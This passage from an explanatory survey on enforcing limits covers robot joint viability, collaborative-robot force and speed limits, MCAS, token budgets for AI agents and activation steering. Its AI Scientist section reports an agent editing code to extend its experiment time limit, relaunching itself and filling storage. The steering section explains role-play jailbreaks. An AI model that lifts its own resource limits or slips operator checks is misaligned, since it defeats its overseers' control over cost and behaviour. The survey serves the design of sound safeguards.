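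Treating a_max as a constant is also a simplification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VRA*, show that an electric motor's braking is weakest at its highest speed. Hard braking needs a large current, and at high speed that current quickly uses up the voltage available to the motor. As the motor slows, voltage becomes available again and the braking gets stronger. If the joint in the example could brake at only 4 rad/s² on average, it would need 0.125 rad to stop from 1 rad/s and would overshoot. The paper's method uses the motor's voltage to compute which accelerations it can produce. On real motors and a four-legged robot with wheels, this reduced the shaking that occurs when a controller commands an impossible acceleration near a limit. It does not by itself guarantee that the joint stays within its limits.

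A whole arm is harder to analyze than one joint, because the torque needed to brake one joint depends on the posture and movement of the others. The classical way to find the viability kernel, the full set of viable states, is to test a grid of states. A six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds, so a grid with only ten values for each would have a trillion points. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) instead computes states exactly on the edge of the kernel and trains a neural network on them. In tests with up to six state variables, it was more than twice as accurate as the best earlier methods for the same computing time.

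They also prove a property that makes speed convenient to limit. If an arm is strong enough to hold itself up in every posture, and a state is viable with respect to its joint limits, then the same posture with all joint speeds scaled down is viable too.

### One range of acceleration at each time step

A digital controller picks an acceleration a, holds it for a short time δt, and picks again. After one step, a joint at angle q with velocity v will be at q + δt·v + ½·δt²·a and moving at v + δt·a. Each limit on the joint's angle or speed therefore becomes a limit on a. Suppose the joint with 0.1 rad left is moving at 0.95 rad/s, its top speed is 2 rad/s, and δt is 0.01 seconds.

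| Limit | Highest acceleration it permits | Value in rad/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength | a_max | 5 |
| Speed after the step | (v_max − v)/δt | 105 |
| Position after the step | 2(q_max − q − δt·v)/δt² | 1,810 |
| Viability after the step | the largest a for which the new speed is viable at the new angle | 0.13 |

The controller uses the smallest of these values as its upper bound and the largest of the lowest permitted values, here the motor's −5, as its lower bound. It can therefore set any acceleration between −5 and 0.13 rad/s². At exactly 1 rad/s, the viability bound also falls to −5, so the controller must brake fully.

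Without the last row, a joint moving at 2 rad/s would pass the position check at every step until it reached the limit. The position row would then require an acceleration of −400 rad/s², eighty times what the motor can deliver. The upper bound on acceleration would be below the lower bound, so no acceleration would be permitted.

Some controllers omit the viability row. The one in *Simultaneous Force and Motion Control in Generalised Coordinates* (Woolfrey, 2026) uses only the first three rows. In simulation, it kept an arm within its joint limits even though one task was designed to drive the arm toward them. This is evidence only for the movements simulated, and a joint that approaches its limit faster could still have too little distance to stop.

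Zanolli and Del Prete compared three ways of enforcing joint limits on a simulated Baxter arm. They gave one joint a target 0.5 rad beyond its limit and applied the largest disturbance they had allowed for, a third of a_max. The one-step checks let the joint exceed both its speed and its position limit. A viability check that ignored disturbances also let it exceed both, but it overshot the position limit by less. The version that allowed for disturbances kept the joint within every limit, including between time steps, but caused larger swings in acceleration near the limit.

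The same range can constrain a robot that learns. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, had a neural network output a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, and mapped it onto the safe range:

a = a_low + (1 + m)/2 · (a_high − a_low)

Every possible output is then a permitted acceleration, so the network cannot break a limit even while learning. They compared this with two ways of penalizing violations, using a simulated seven-joint arm rewarded for moving fast. The "soft" penalty gradually reduced the reward once a joint passed half of its position or speed limit. The "hard" penalty set the reward to zero after a violation. The results below are from 1,000 runs at 240 decisions per second.

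| Method | Runs with a violation | Average speed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 0% | 0.91 |
| Soft penalty | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Hard penalty | 52.7% | 0.71 |

The built-in range was safer and let the arm move faster. An arm trained with the soft penalty gives up part of its permitted range to avoid losing reward, while an arm with a built-in range can use all of it. This favors a limit that holds at every step over one the agent has to learn, at least when a formula for the limit exists.

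Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, tested these bounds on a real seven-joint arm and also required that the arm not hit itself or nearby objects. Neither of these two added constraints has a simple formula. To learn when the arm would hit itself, they simulated full braking from three million states and trained a network to predict which ones ended in a collision. The network was right in 99.3% of test cases. The controller treats the joint limits and self-collision as hard constraints. When it cannot satisfy every constraint at once, it can relax only the one on outside objects, at a penalty.

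### From a tolerable force to a maximum speed

Engineers can also derive an internal constraint from an outcome they want to prevent. In collaborative robotics, people and robots share a workspace and may touch, either by accident or as part of the job. One permitted method, power and force limiting, allows this contact as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for the part of the body involved.

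*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that methods that stop the robot once it detects a contact are too slow to reduce the first spike of force by much. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, which requires a formula that converts a force into a speed.

The limits come mainly from measurements of pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Pain begins before injury, so the limits leave a margin. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set out the limits and a simple collision model, in which the robot is a mass m_R, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a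 spring of stiffness k.

When the robot arrives at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives this shared speed as m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by then is

½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

All of it is stored in the spring. A spring that pushes with force F holds the energy F²/(2k), and the force is greatest at this moment. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

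v_max = F_max/√(μ·k)

For a worked example, take the hand. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for hands and fingers as a maximum force of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The force limit is for sustained contact. For a contact shorter than half a second it doubles to 280 N, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 12 kg, and

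μ = 12 × 0.6/12.6 = 0.57 kg

v_max = 280/√(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

This result assumes that the hand can move away. If the robot traps it against a table, the hand behaves like a very large mass, and μ rises to the robot's full 12 kg. The contact is also sustained, so the limit is 140 N again. The maximum speed is then 140/√(12 × 75,000), or about 0.15 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 adjusts the force limit for sustained contact but doesn't change the masses when a body part is trapped. They recommend the stricter calculation wherever trapping can happen.

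The safe speed also depends on the body part. For the face, the table gives a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. Under the limits for sustained contact, the same arm could hit a free hand at 0.68 m/s but a face at only 0.13 m/s. A robot that can't tell which part of a person it might hit has to use the lowest speed that applies.

Once someone has chosen these numbers, the robot only has to check its own speed. But the person's pain threshold, the softness of their tissue and their freedom to move are now constants in a formula, which is only as good as those constants. The specification itself, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), notes that its force limits "are expected to evolve".

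The constants on the robot's side can be wrong too. Zanella and colleagues explain that an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of impact. The formula's estimate, half the moving mass plus the payload, is often too high, which slows the robot for no benefit. In some postures it is too low, and the formula then permits too high a speed. Contact area also matters, because the force a person can tolerate is the tolerable pressure multiplied by that area. A sharp tool can reduce the contact area and therefore the safe speed.

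In the formula, v is the robot's speed relative to the person. If someone's hand moves toward the arm at 1 m/s, a limit of 1.35 m/s means the arm can move toward the hand at only 0.35 m/s.

Designers can raise the permitted speed in several ways. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which lowers m_R in the formula. The higher speed then depends on the controller working properly. Another method is to pad the robot. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the formula allowed a robot 0.13 m/s where it might trap a hand, but collision measurements supported 0.45 m/s once the robot had a soft skin wired to its emergency stop. The formula's predictions improved when the researchers accounted for the skin's softness.

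A third option is to apply the low speed only when someone is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticizes most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers have the robot switch between force limiting and a rule based on distance. This makes the robot more productive, but requires it to detect where people are.

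### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

In February 2025, ISO published a revision of its two-part standard ISO 10218 that absorbed most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force and pressure limits moved unchanged into an annex of Part 2.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the conditions for Class I, working from the final draft:

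- The moving parts of the manipulator, which is the arm itself, have a mass of 10 kg or less.
- The arm can exert a force of at most 50 N.
- The tool point at the end of the arm can move at no more than 250 mm/s.

A robot that fails any of these conditions belongs to Class II. The class depends on the most the manipulator can physically do, ignoring its safety functions. An arm that can move at 1 m/s is therefore in Class II even if its software limits it to 250 mm/s. The warehouse robot's speed rule set the same limit, 0.25 m/s, but a governor could enforce it, whereas a Class I limit has to be a property of the machine.

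Because of this strictness, the manufacturer can use less reliable safety functions. Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. A Class II robot's safety functions generally need level d, but a Class I robot's need only level b, which a single circuit without self-monitoring can reach. The lower requirement makes sense if a failed circuit can't make the arm exceed the three limits on mass, force and speed. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every part of the body in the Mainz study. Over the smallest contact area in the test method, 0.5 cm², that force produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the pain threshold. They note that another passage in the draft gives the smallest area as 1 cm², and ask for clarification.

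None of this makes a Class I robot safe for every job. ISO's *Robotics* (Part 1) treats the robot as an incomplete machine and defines it as the manipulator, its controls and the means of programming it. The definition excludes the end-effector (the gripper, welding gun or other device at the end of the arm). Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its end-effector, the workpiece, the program and any supporting equipment.

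A sharp tool shows why the standard needs both parts. A light, compliant arm, one that gives way when pushed, might meet all three conditions for Class I. With a padded gripper that touches a person over 10 cm², its maximum force of 50 N produces a pressure of 5 N/cm². With a blade whose tip touches over 1 mm², the same force produces 5,000 N/cm², fifty times the pressure in the Class I calculation. The arm still meets every limit on its mass, force and speed, so only an assessment of the whole application can reveal the danger.

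For the same reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in Part 1. ISO states that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision also incorporated material from separate documents, including guidance on end-effectors and loading by hand.

The split leaves a lot of work to the integrator, the company that builds the application. Suppose the job requires a protective stop at level c, but the robot's own stop reaches only level b. Ferraro and colleagues explain that if stopping the application depends on both the robot and the end-effector, a better circuit in the end-effector doesn't help, because the weaker of the two limits the whole chain. The integrator has to improve the robot's part or add an external safety function.

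If a robot's base moves, the mass of the base counts toward the 10 kg, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II. Part 1 excludes the hazards of driving, so an arm on a warehouse vehicle can meet every requirement of Part 1 even if the vehicle carrying it could run over someone's foot.

### When the enforcement does the damage

A layer that enforces a limit acts on sensor readings, which may be wrong. Zanolli and Del Prete's rule for a joint that has passed q_max is to accelerate it back toward the permitted range as hard as possible. This is sensible if the joint really is out of range. But if the angle sensor is stuck at a value above q_max, the rule drives a healthy joint backward at full power for as long as the reading stays wrong.

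Something similar happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up, so the pilot needed less force to keep pulling it higher. Certification rules require that an airplane approaching a stall need a continued pull from the pilot and not pitch up abnormally by itself.

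Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the airplane handle as the rules required at high angles of attack when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did not cap the angle of attack, and it is often imprecisely called an anti-stall system. However, a panel of international aviation regulators wrote in 2019 that it could not completely rule out that MCAS also worked as stall protection.

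In its original form, MCAS used only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches, and each time it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

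On both flights, MCAS responded as designed to the angle it received. A robot arm with a doubtful sensor can usually stop and wait for a technician, but an airplane has to keep flying, so a false correction can be as dangerous as the condition it was meant to correct. The version that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

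## Budgets for time, computation and money

A budget is an internal constraint on the total amount of a resource an agent uses over a whole task, whereas a joint limit caps one value at each moment. Software agents need budgets for processor time, money and tokens. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models read and write, and model providers charge by the token.

Without a budget, a small fault can become expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed a four-agent research system in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of requests for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived.

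### A running balance

The simplest budget is a balance b that starts at the full amount and falls with every step:

b ← b − cost

Before each step, a layer outside the agent compares the amount the step would use with the remaining balance, b, and blocks the step if it would use more than b. With a balance of 10 and steps that use 4 each, the agent can take two steps, and the layer blocks the third because only 2 remain. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* that the balance never falls below zero under this rule. The layer must have the amount for each step in advance, and the agent needs some option, such as doing nothing, that uses none of the budget.

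In terms of constrained Markov decision processes, the rule caps the total cost of every run, not just the expected total, from the first run of training. Every state with a balance of zero or more is viable because an agent can stop spending at once, whereas a moving joint needs time to stop.

Time is an exception because it passes even when the agent does nothing, and a rented server may cost money while idle. An agent may also need part of its budget to finish properly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses coding tasks in which even declaring the task complete uses some of the budget. Under a hard cap, an agent that used its whole budget on the work could not submit it.

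A budget is much easier to guarantee than an outcome, as one test by Mguni and colleagues shows. Their agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The budget can be enforced just by removing every dose that exceeds what is left of it. A limit on blood sugar also depends on how the body responds, so for such limits their method simulates a short stretch of the future and rejects a dose if the simulated patient enters a prohibited state. This check can fail if the simulation is inaccurate.

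### Charging afterwards and reserving beforehand

The cost of a call to a language model depends partly on the length of the reply, which is not known until the reply is complete. Many budget tools therefore subtract the cost after each reply and check the balance before the next call.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10,000 tokens and has used 7,000. Its next prompt is 2,500 tokens long, and the provider will cut off the reply at 2,000 tokens. A tool that deducts tokens only after each call would allow this one, because 3,000 tokens remain. If the reply is 1,500 tokens long, the call uses 4,000 tokens and the agent ends 1,000 tokens over budget.

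A tool that reserves tokens before a call calculates the worst case, 2,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 tokens, and refuses the call because this exceeds 3,000. The agent can still make the call by capping the reply at 500 tokens, which lowers the worst case to exactly 3,000.

*BOSS* (2026), which presents a method for sampling and selecting a model's answers under a fixed token budget, states the general rule. The program sends a call only if

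C + tok(p) + L ≤ B

where C is the number of tokens used so far, tok(p) the length of the prompt, L the longest reply the provider will return, and B the budget. Since the reply can never be longer than L, the total never exceeds B. After the call, the program charges the actual cost and the unused part of the reservation becomes available again.

Ye and Tan acknowledge that counting a call's usage only after it finishes cannot stop a single large call, only the calls that follow it. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Time limits have the same gap. If a tool checks the clock only between calls, a call that starts in the last minute of a one-hour budget may run well past the limit, unless the tool also sets the call's timeout to the time remaining.

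### A catalog of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets or ran up unintended costs. The cases come from 21 agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The full catalog has 110 entries because it also includes feature requests, borderline cases and gaps that framework maintainers acknowledged.

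In the largest group in the full catalog, with 27 entries, an agent kept retrying something that failed. In 22 entries users could not properly see what the agent was spending, in 12 the framework had no adequate budget feature, and in 11 the trouble came from handing work to several agents at once. These groups are rough, because a second rater agreed well with Khan on which entries were confirmed overruns but only moderately on what had caused them.

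One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. In another case, a component that observed an agent's activity used up to 2 million tokens in one call, so the monitoring itself caused runaway costs.

Khan notes that the catalog shows that overspending recurs, but not what share of agents overspend, because it covers projects chosen partly for their users' complaints about costs. As a check, Khan took 20 popular projects without using the keywords and found similar reports in 12 of them, though one person classified all the reports and many of them rest on partial evidence.

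Khan then tested six ways of limiting an agent that keeps retrying a task, with a spending cap of two US cents. Three of them limited the number of steps, rounds or turns, and two tracked spending but checked it after each call. All five went over the cap in 30 of 30 runs. The sixth, Khan's own library, reserves the worst-case cost before each call and never went over the cap.

The step limits failed because the number of steps is a poor proxy for cost. Each step costs more when a model writes long replies, and with one provider's model the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap.

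The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because Khan set the models to give nearly the same reply each time. Another 160 runs with more varied replies also produced no overruns and no needless refusals. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did as well as Khan's library, so the benefit came from reserving budget beforehand.

### Several subagents drawing on one balance

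Reservation becomes harder when several subagents draw on the same balance. Khan reproduced the problem with three subagents that started at the same time. The cap was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. Each call had an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23.

In the uncoordinated version, each subagent checked the shared balance, made its call and recorded the cost when the reply arrived. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, which programmers call a race condition. Each found 60 units, concluded that 31 would fit and went ahead, and together they spent 3 × 23 = 69.

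One remedy is a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve its share. Another is to divide the budget before the subagents start.

| Version | Cap | Subagents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
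| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, which repeated the lock in another programming language with a much shorter prompt, also had no overruns in 30 runs.

In the third row of the table, the cap holds because no work gets done. Each subagent received 20 units, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start. The lock also blocked more than necessary. Two calls would have used only 46 units, but their reservations totaled 62. If the subagents had run one after another, the first would have left 37 units after its refund, enough for the second to start.

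The unlocked version exceeds the cap only when three calls together cost more than the cap, so it would have passed the same test with a cap of 100. A developer who tests the program with a generous budget may therefore never see the fault.

Khan's library guards against this mistake by using the programming language Rust to make the budget a value that a program can hand over but cannot copy. Once the program has split the budget, the original no longer exists. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty program, and the compiler rejected all of them. Correct locking gives the same result at run time, but the developer has to remember to use it.

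### Over-reservation and the provider's figures

A worst-case reservation ties up money that the agent will mostly not spend. Khan's standard estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. By Khan's calculation, an operator who runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50 would reserve about $3,000 to spend $500. This matters most to customers who pay in advance. An exact token count cuts the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost but adds one to two seconds to every call.

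Over-reservation also reduces how much work gets done. In a trial with a real agent framework, Khan capped spending at five cents for 40 tasks that would together have cost about 7.3 cents. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and total spending came to 4.04 cents. Almost a fifth of the budget was left over, but that was not enough to cover the worst-case cost of another task.

The guarantee also depends on the provider. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for this text without returning it. According to Khan, the usual limit on reply length does not bound the hidden part, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply. In the earlier example, the provider could charge for 2,500 to 25,000 hidden tokens on top of the 500 visible ones. L is then no longer the worst case, so the inequality guarantees nothing. For such models, Khan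 recommends using the provider's cap on reasoning as the main limit and the reservation as a second layer.

The refund after each call depends on the usage the provider reports. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures, and a stream may never deliver a final count if the user cancels it halfway. Khan tested the effect of underreporting by a provider in a simulation with 1,000 sessions per condition.

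| True cost compared with the reported cost | Sessions over the cap | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0% |
| 2 times as high | 666 | 14% |
| 5 times as high | 1,000 | 138% |
| 10 times as high | 1,000 | 354% |

The library can't detect any of this, because it receives only the reported figures. Comparing its records with the actual bill every three calls would reduce the overshoot. When the true cost was five times the reported cost, this cut the average overshoot from 138% to 23%.

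An operator can also avoid relying on the usage reports by treating every reservation as spent, with no refunds. The cap then holds as long as the worst-case estimate is right, but the agent loses most of its budget to reservations. Spending is a metered variable, like the angle of a robot's joint, but the company that bills for tokens also controls their meter, whereas the robot's owner installs the joint sensor.

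### Splitting a budget on delegation

An agent that stays within its own budget can still spend without limit through subagents, unless their spending counts too. Ye and Tan require the allowances that an agent hands out to add up to no more than its own budget:

Σ bⱼ ≤ B

A subagent that delegates further has to follow the same rule, so the total allowance stays within B however many layers of subagents there are. The proposal also includes keeping 10–15% in reserve for coordination and surprises, and returning whatever a subagent doesn't use to a common pool.

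The test of this rule used 50 research topics and a chain of three agents: one gathered material, one analyzed it and one wrote the report. The allowances never added up to more than the total, but this was also the test in which an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. The rule limits the allowances, but without a reservation before each call, agents can still exceed them.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's balance, so that no part of the budget can be used twice. A parent with a limit on tokens, tool calls or dollars can't create a child without one.

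Because of a bug, an early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by splitting it. Suppose a parent with 50,000 tokens gives a child −20,000. The library subtracts −20,000 from the parent's balance, which leaves the parent with 70,000. The two allowances still add up to 50,000, so a check on the total would not detect the error. The child can't spend anything, but the parent can spend 20,000 more tokens than it was granted.

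A safe split therefore also needs every allowance to be zero or more. Sikaroudi corrected the bug in the next version, which accepts only finite, non-negative amounts. The same update fixed a second bug that let agents keep running after they had spent their dollar budget. Khan's library stores each balance as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for long-lived agents, instead counts whatever an agent uses against its own budget and the budget of every agent above it in the chain. Subagents can then draw on the same budget as needed, without dividing it in advance. However, the records have to stay synchronized, or the race between the three subagents will happen again.

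### Whether agents can keep to a budget themselves

All of these methods enforce a budget from outside. It would be simpler to tell the agent its budget and let it plan within it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* on a short arithmetic problem, using GPT-4o-mini, an early and small model by current standards.

| Instruction | Tokens used |
|---|---|
| No budget | 258 |
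| Use fewer than 50 tokens | 86 |
| Use fewer than 10 tokens | 157 |

Stating a budget made the answer shorter, but the model exceeded both budgets and wrote a longer answer under the stricter one than under the looser one. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with other problems and a second model. They think a model that cannot meet a very tight budget falls back on its usual way of reasoning.

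Training helps a model keep to its budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to use markers that appear in its text as it writes, showing how much of the budget remains. The trained model used most of its budget and didn't exceed it by much. The untrained model followed stated limits poorly, and a model trained with an earlier method often stopped too soon and left budget unused, which can hurt its answers to hard problems.

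Lamb and colleagues studied multi-step agents that see their remaining balance at every step. Small untrained models struggled to succeed within budget even with this information. Training that penalized overspending improved both their success within budget and their compliance, and the improvement carried over to budgets they had not seen.

Compliance and success depended on the form of the penalty. If an agent receives zero both for going over budget and for failing within it, it has no reason to stop once a task looks hopeless. A reward of −1 for any overspending gives it a reason, and generally produced the best compliance. A penalty that grew with the amount of overspending most often produced the highest rate of success within budget. Lamb and colleagues also warn against averaging over different budgets, because an agent could then exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the generous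 ones.

To plan its use of resources, an agent has to estimate how much the rest of the task will require. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models that newer ones have since overtaken. Each model first did a task without a budget. The researchers then replayed the record up to each step and asked the model either to give a range that would contain the remaining resource use or to say that the task had become impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse.

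The range contained the true cost in about half of the cases for the best combination of model and task, and in none for the worst. For every model and every kind of task, estimates were more often too low than too high. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at predicting their cost.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run at the first judgment of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

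Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable from 25.5% to about 90%, but its cost ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. An agent's own forecast can therefore help it decide when to give up, but setting a cap requires the worst-case calculation.

Telling agents their budget can be combined with enforcing it from outside, though the effects are then hard to separate. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan found that agents with a stated and enforced budget used 90% fewer tokens than agents without one, but the budgeted agents were also limited to three attempts instead of six. They solved 52.9% of the problems, and the others solved 60.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems, a real loss of several points could easily go undetected.

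### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024 Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that came up with ideas for machine-learning research, ran the experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* treats this as deliberately removing a restriction on resources, and as an early example of the tendency to acquire resources as a means to almost any goal.

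A reader who had gone through the released code disagreed in a comment under the post. Nothing in the prompts told the system to leave the time limit alone, and the limit appeared to be in the experiment file, which the system had been asked to edit. The reader inferred the limit's location from a screenshot because the older code was not public, and acknowledged that that code might have contained a note against changing the limit. In the released version, the limit is in the separate program that runs the experiments, which the system can't change.

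Another commenter compared the edit to a junior engineer raising a timeout to make a failing test pass, without understanding what the test is for. On this reading, the system wasn't trying to escape anything. The commenter added that the motive may matter little, because the limit failed either way.

The reply is persuasive as an account of the system's behavior, since an agent can hardly break a rule that nobody gave it. But the developers thought they had imposed a limit, and it failed because of where they put it. A time limit inside the experiment can stop a program that is slow by accident, but it can't constrain an agent whose job is to rewrite that program. The limit has to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot write to, using a clock the agent cannot alter.

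In two other incidents from the same project, the system used resources that had no effective limit. In one run, it wrote code that launched the system repeatedly until someone stopped it by hand. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A time limit on each experiment would not have prevented either incident. The developers recommended running the system in a sealed-off environment with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

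### Effects that outlast the accounts

Even a correctly placed budget can fail if its spending records become inaccurate after the agent acts. Suppose a maintenance agent orders a spare wheel for $80. The budget layer reserves $100 and sends the order, and the supplier accepts it, but the agent's computer crashes before recording the price. When the computer restarts, its records show a reservation but no purchase.

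Zhang explains that the layer can't undo the order by correcting its own records, because the supplier's system is not part of them. It also can't treat a missing reply, a timeout or a crash as evidence that the order failed. If the layer released the $100 and tried again, the warehouse might receive two wheels.

*Agent libOS* therefore records the planned action and reserves its maximum cost before sending a request. It releases the reservation only if it can establish that the request was never sent. If the request may have been sent and no better measurement of the cost exists, it charges the full reservation, marks the outcome as unknown and does not retry automatically. In the example, the agent would lose $20 of its budget until someone found the invoice, but it would not exceed its cap.

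A check that doesn't reserve anything offers less protection, since another agent may spend the same money between the check and the order. Staying within a budget also doesn't show whether the wheel was worth buying, or whether a command that uses almost none of it will delete a valuable file. Zhang's system treats permission as a separate requirement, so an agent with $100 left still needs authority to place an order. Returning the wheel would be another operation that also needs permission.

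## Bounds on a neural network's activations and penalties on its written reasoning

A token budget limits how much a language model computes, whatever the computation is about. Developers have also tried to limit the content of the computation, both in the network's intermediate results, which are lists of numbers, and in the text that many models write while working toward an answer.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation. Each layer takes the vector from the layer below as input and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

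A program can read an activation exactly, without the noise of a joint sensor, but the activation is harder to interpret than a joint angle. Engineers designed the joint, so they know what a reading of 0.5 rad means. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 3,000th number in a network's twentieth layer, and training set the weights that produce it to whatever values gave good results.

Researchers have found that many traits of a model's behavior correspond to directions in this space of vectors. If v is a vector of length 1, the projection of an activation h onto v is

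⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

and it measures how far h extends in the direction of v. A common way to find v is to average the activations from text that shows a trait, average those from text that doesn't, and subtract. Suppose a network had only two numbers per layer, and polite replies averaged (4, 1) while rude ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so politeness has the direction (1, 0).

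### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the same network can also play a pirate or a ghost. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, exploit this by asking the model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. They used three models with public weights, none of them frontier models. These were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3 32B with its written reasoning switched off.

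The researchers drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five instructions and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. If a role had at least ten fully played answers, the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for the role. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself. The axis at each layer is then

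Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

They also computed the direction along which the role vectors differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie toward one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans toward the other. At the middle layer of each model, this direction's cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Inside the network, these characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

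Lu and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behavior by adding a multiple of it to the activations, a technique called steering. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks.

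A model can also move away from the assistant end of the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near that end when helping with code or writing, but moved away when a user worked through emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis.

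### A floor under one component

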